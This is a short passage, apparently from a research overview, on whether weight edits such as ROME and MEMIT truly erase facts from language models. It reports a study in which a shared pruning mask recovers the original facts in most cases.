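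The two sets can share layers, so they are not always separate routes. It is also unclear whether the models use the deeper set in normal operation. But the search did not try every combination and may have missed other sets. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store facts partly according to the format of the task, so testing only one format could miss a surviving copy of a fact.

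Editing a model's weights can also hide a fact without erasing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, which change MLP weights to replace one fact with another. The edited models' answers suggested that the original facts were gone, since the models preferred them to the replacements in at most 7.2% of cases. The researchers then trained a single mask, shared across many edits, that set between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used to train the mask, the models again preferred the original fact in 68 to 82% of cases. The mask could not have learned those answers, so the edited models must still have contained them.
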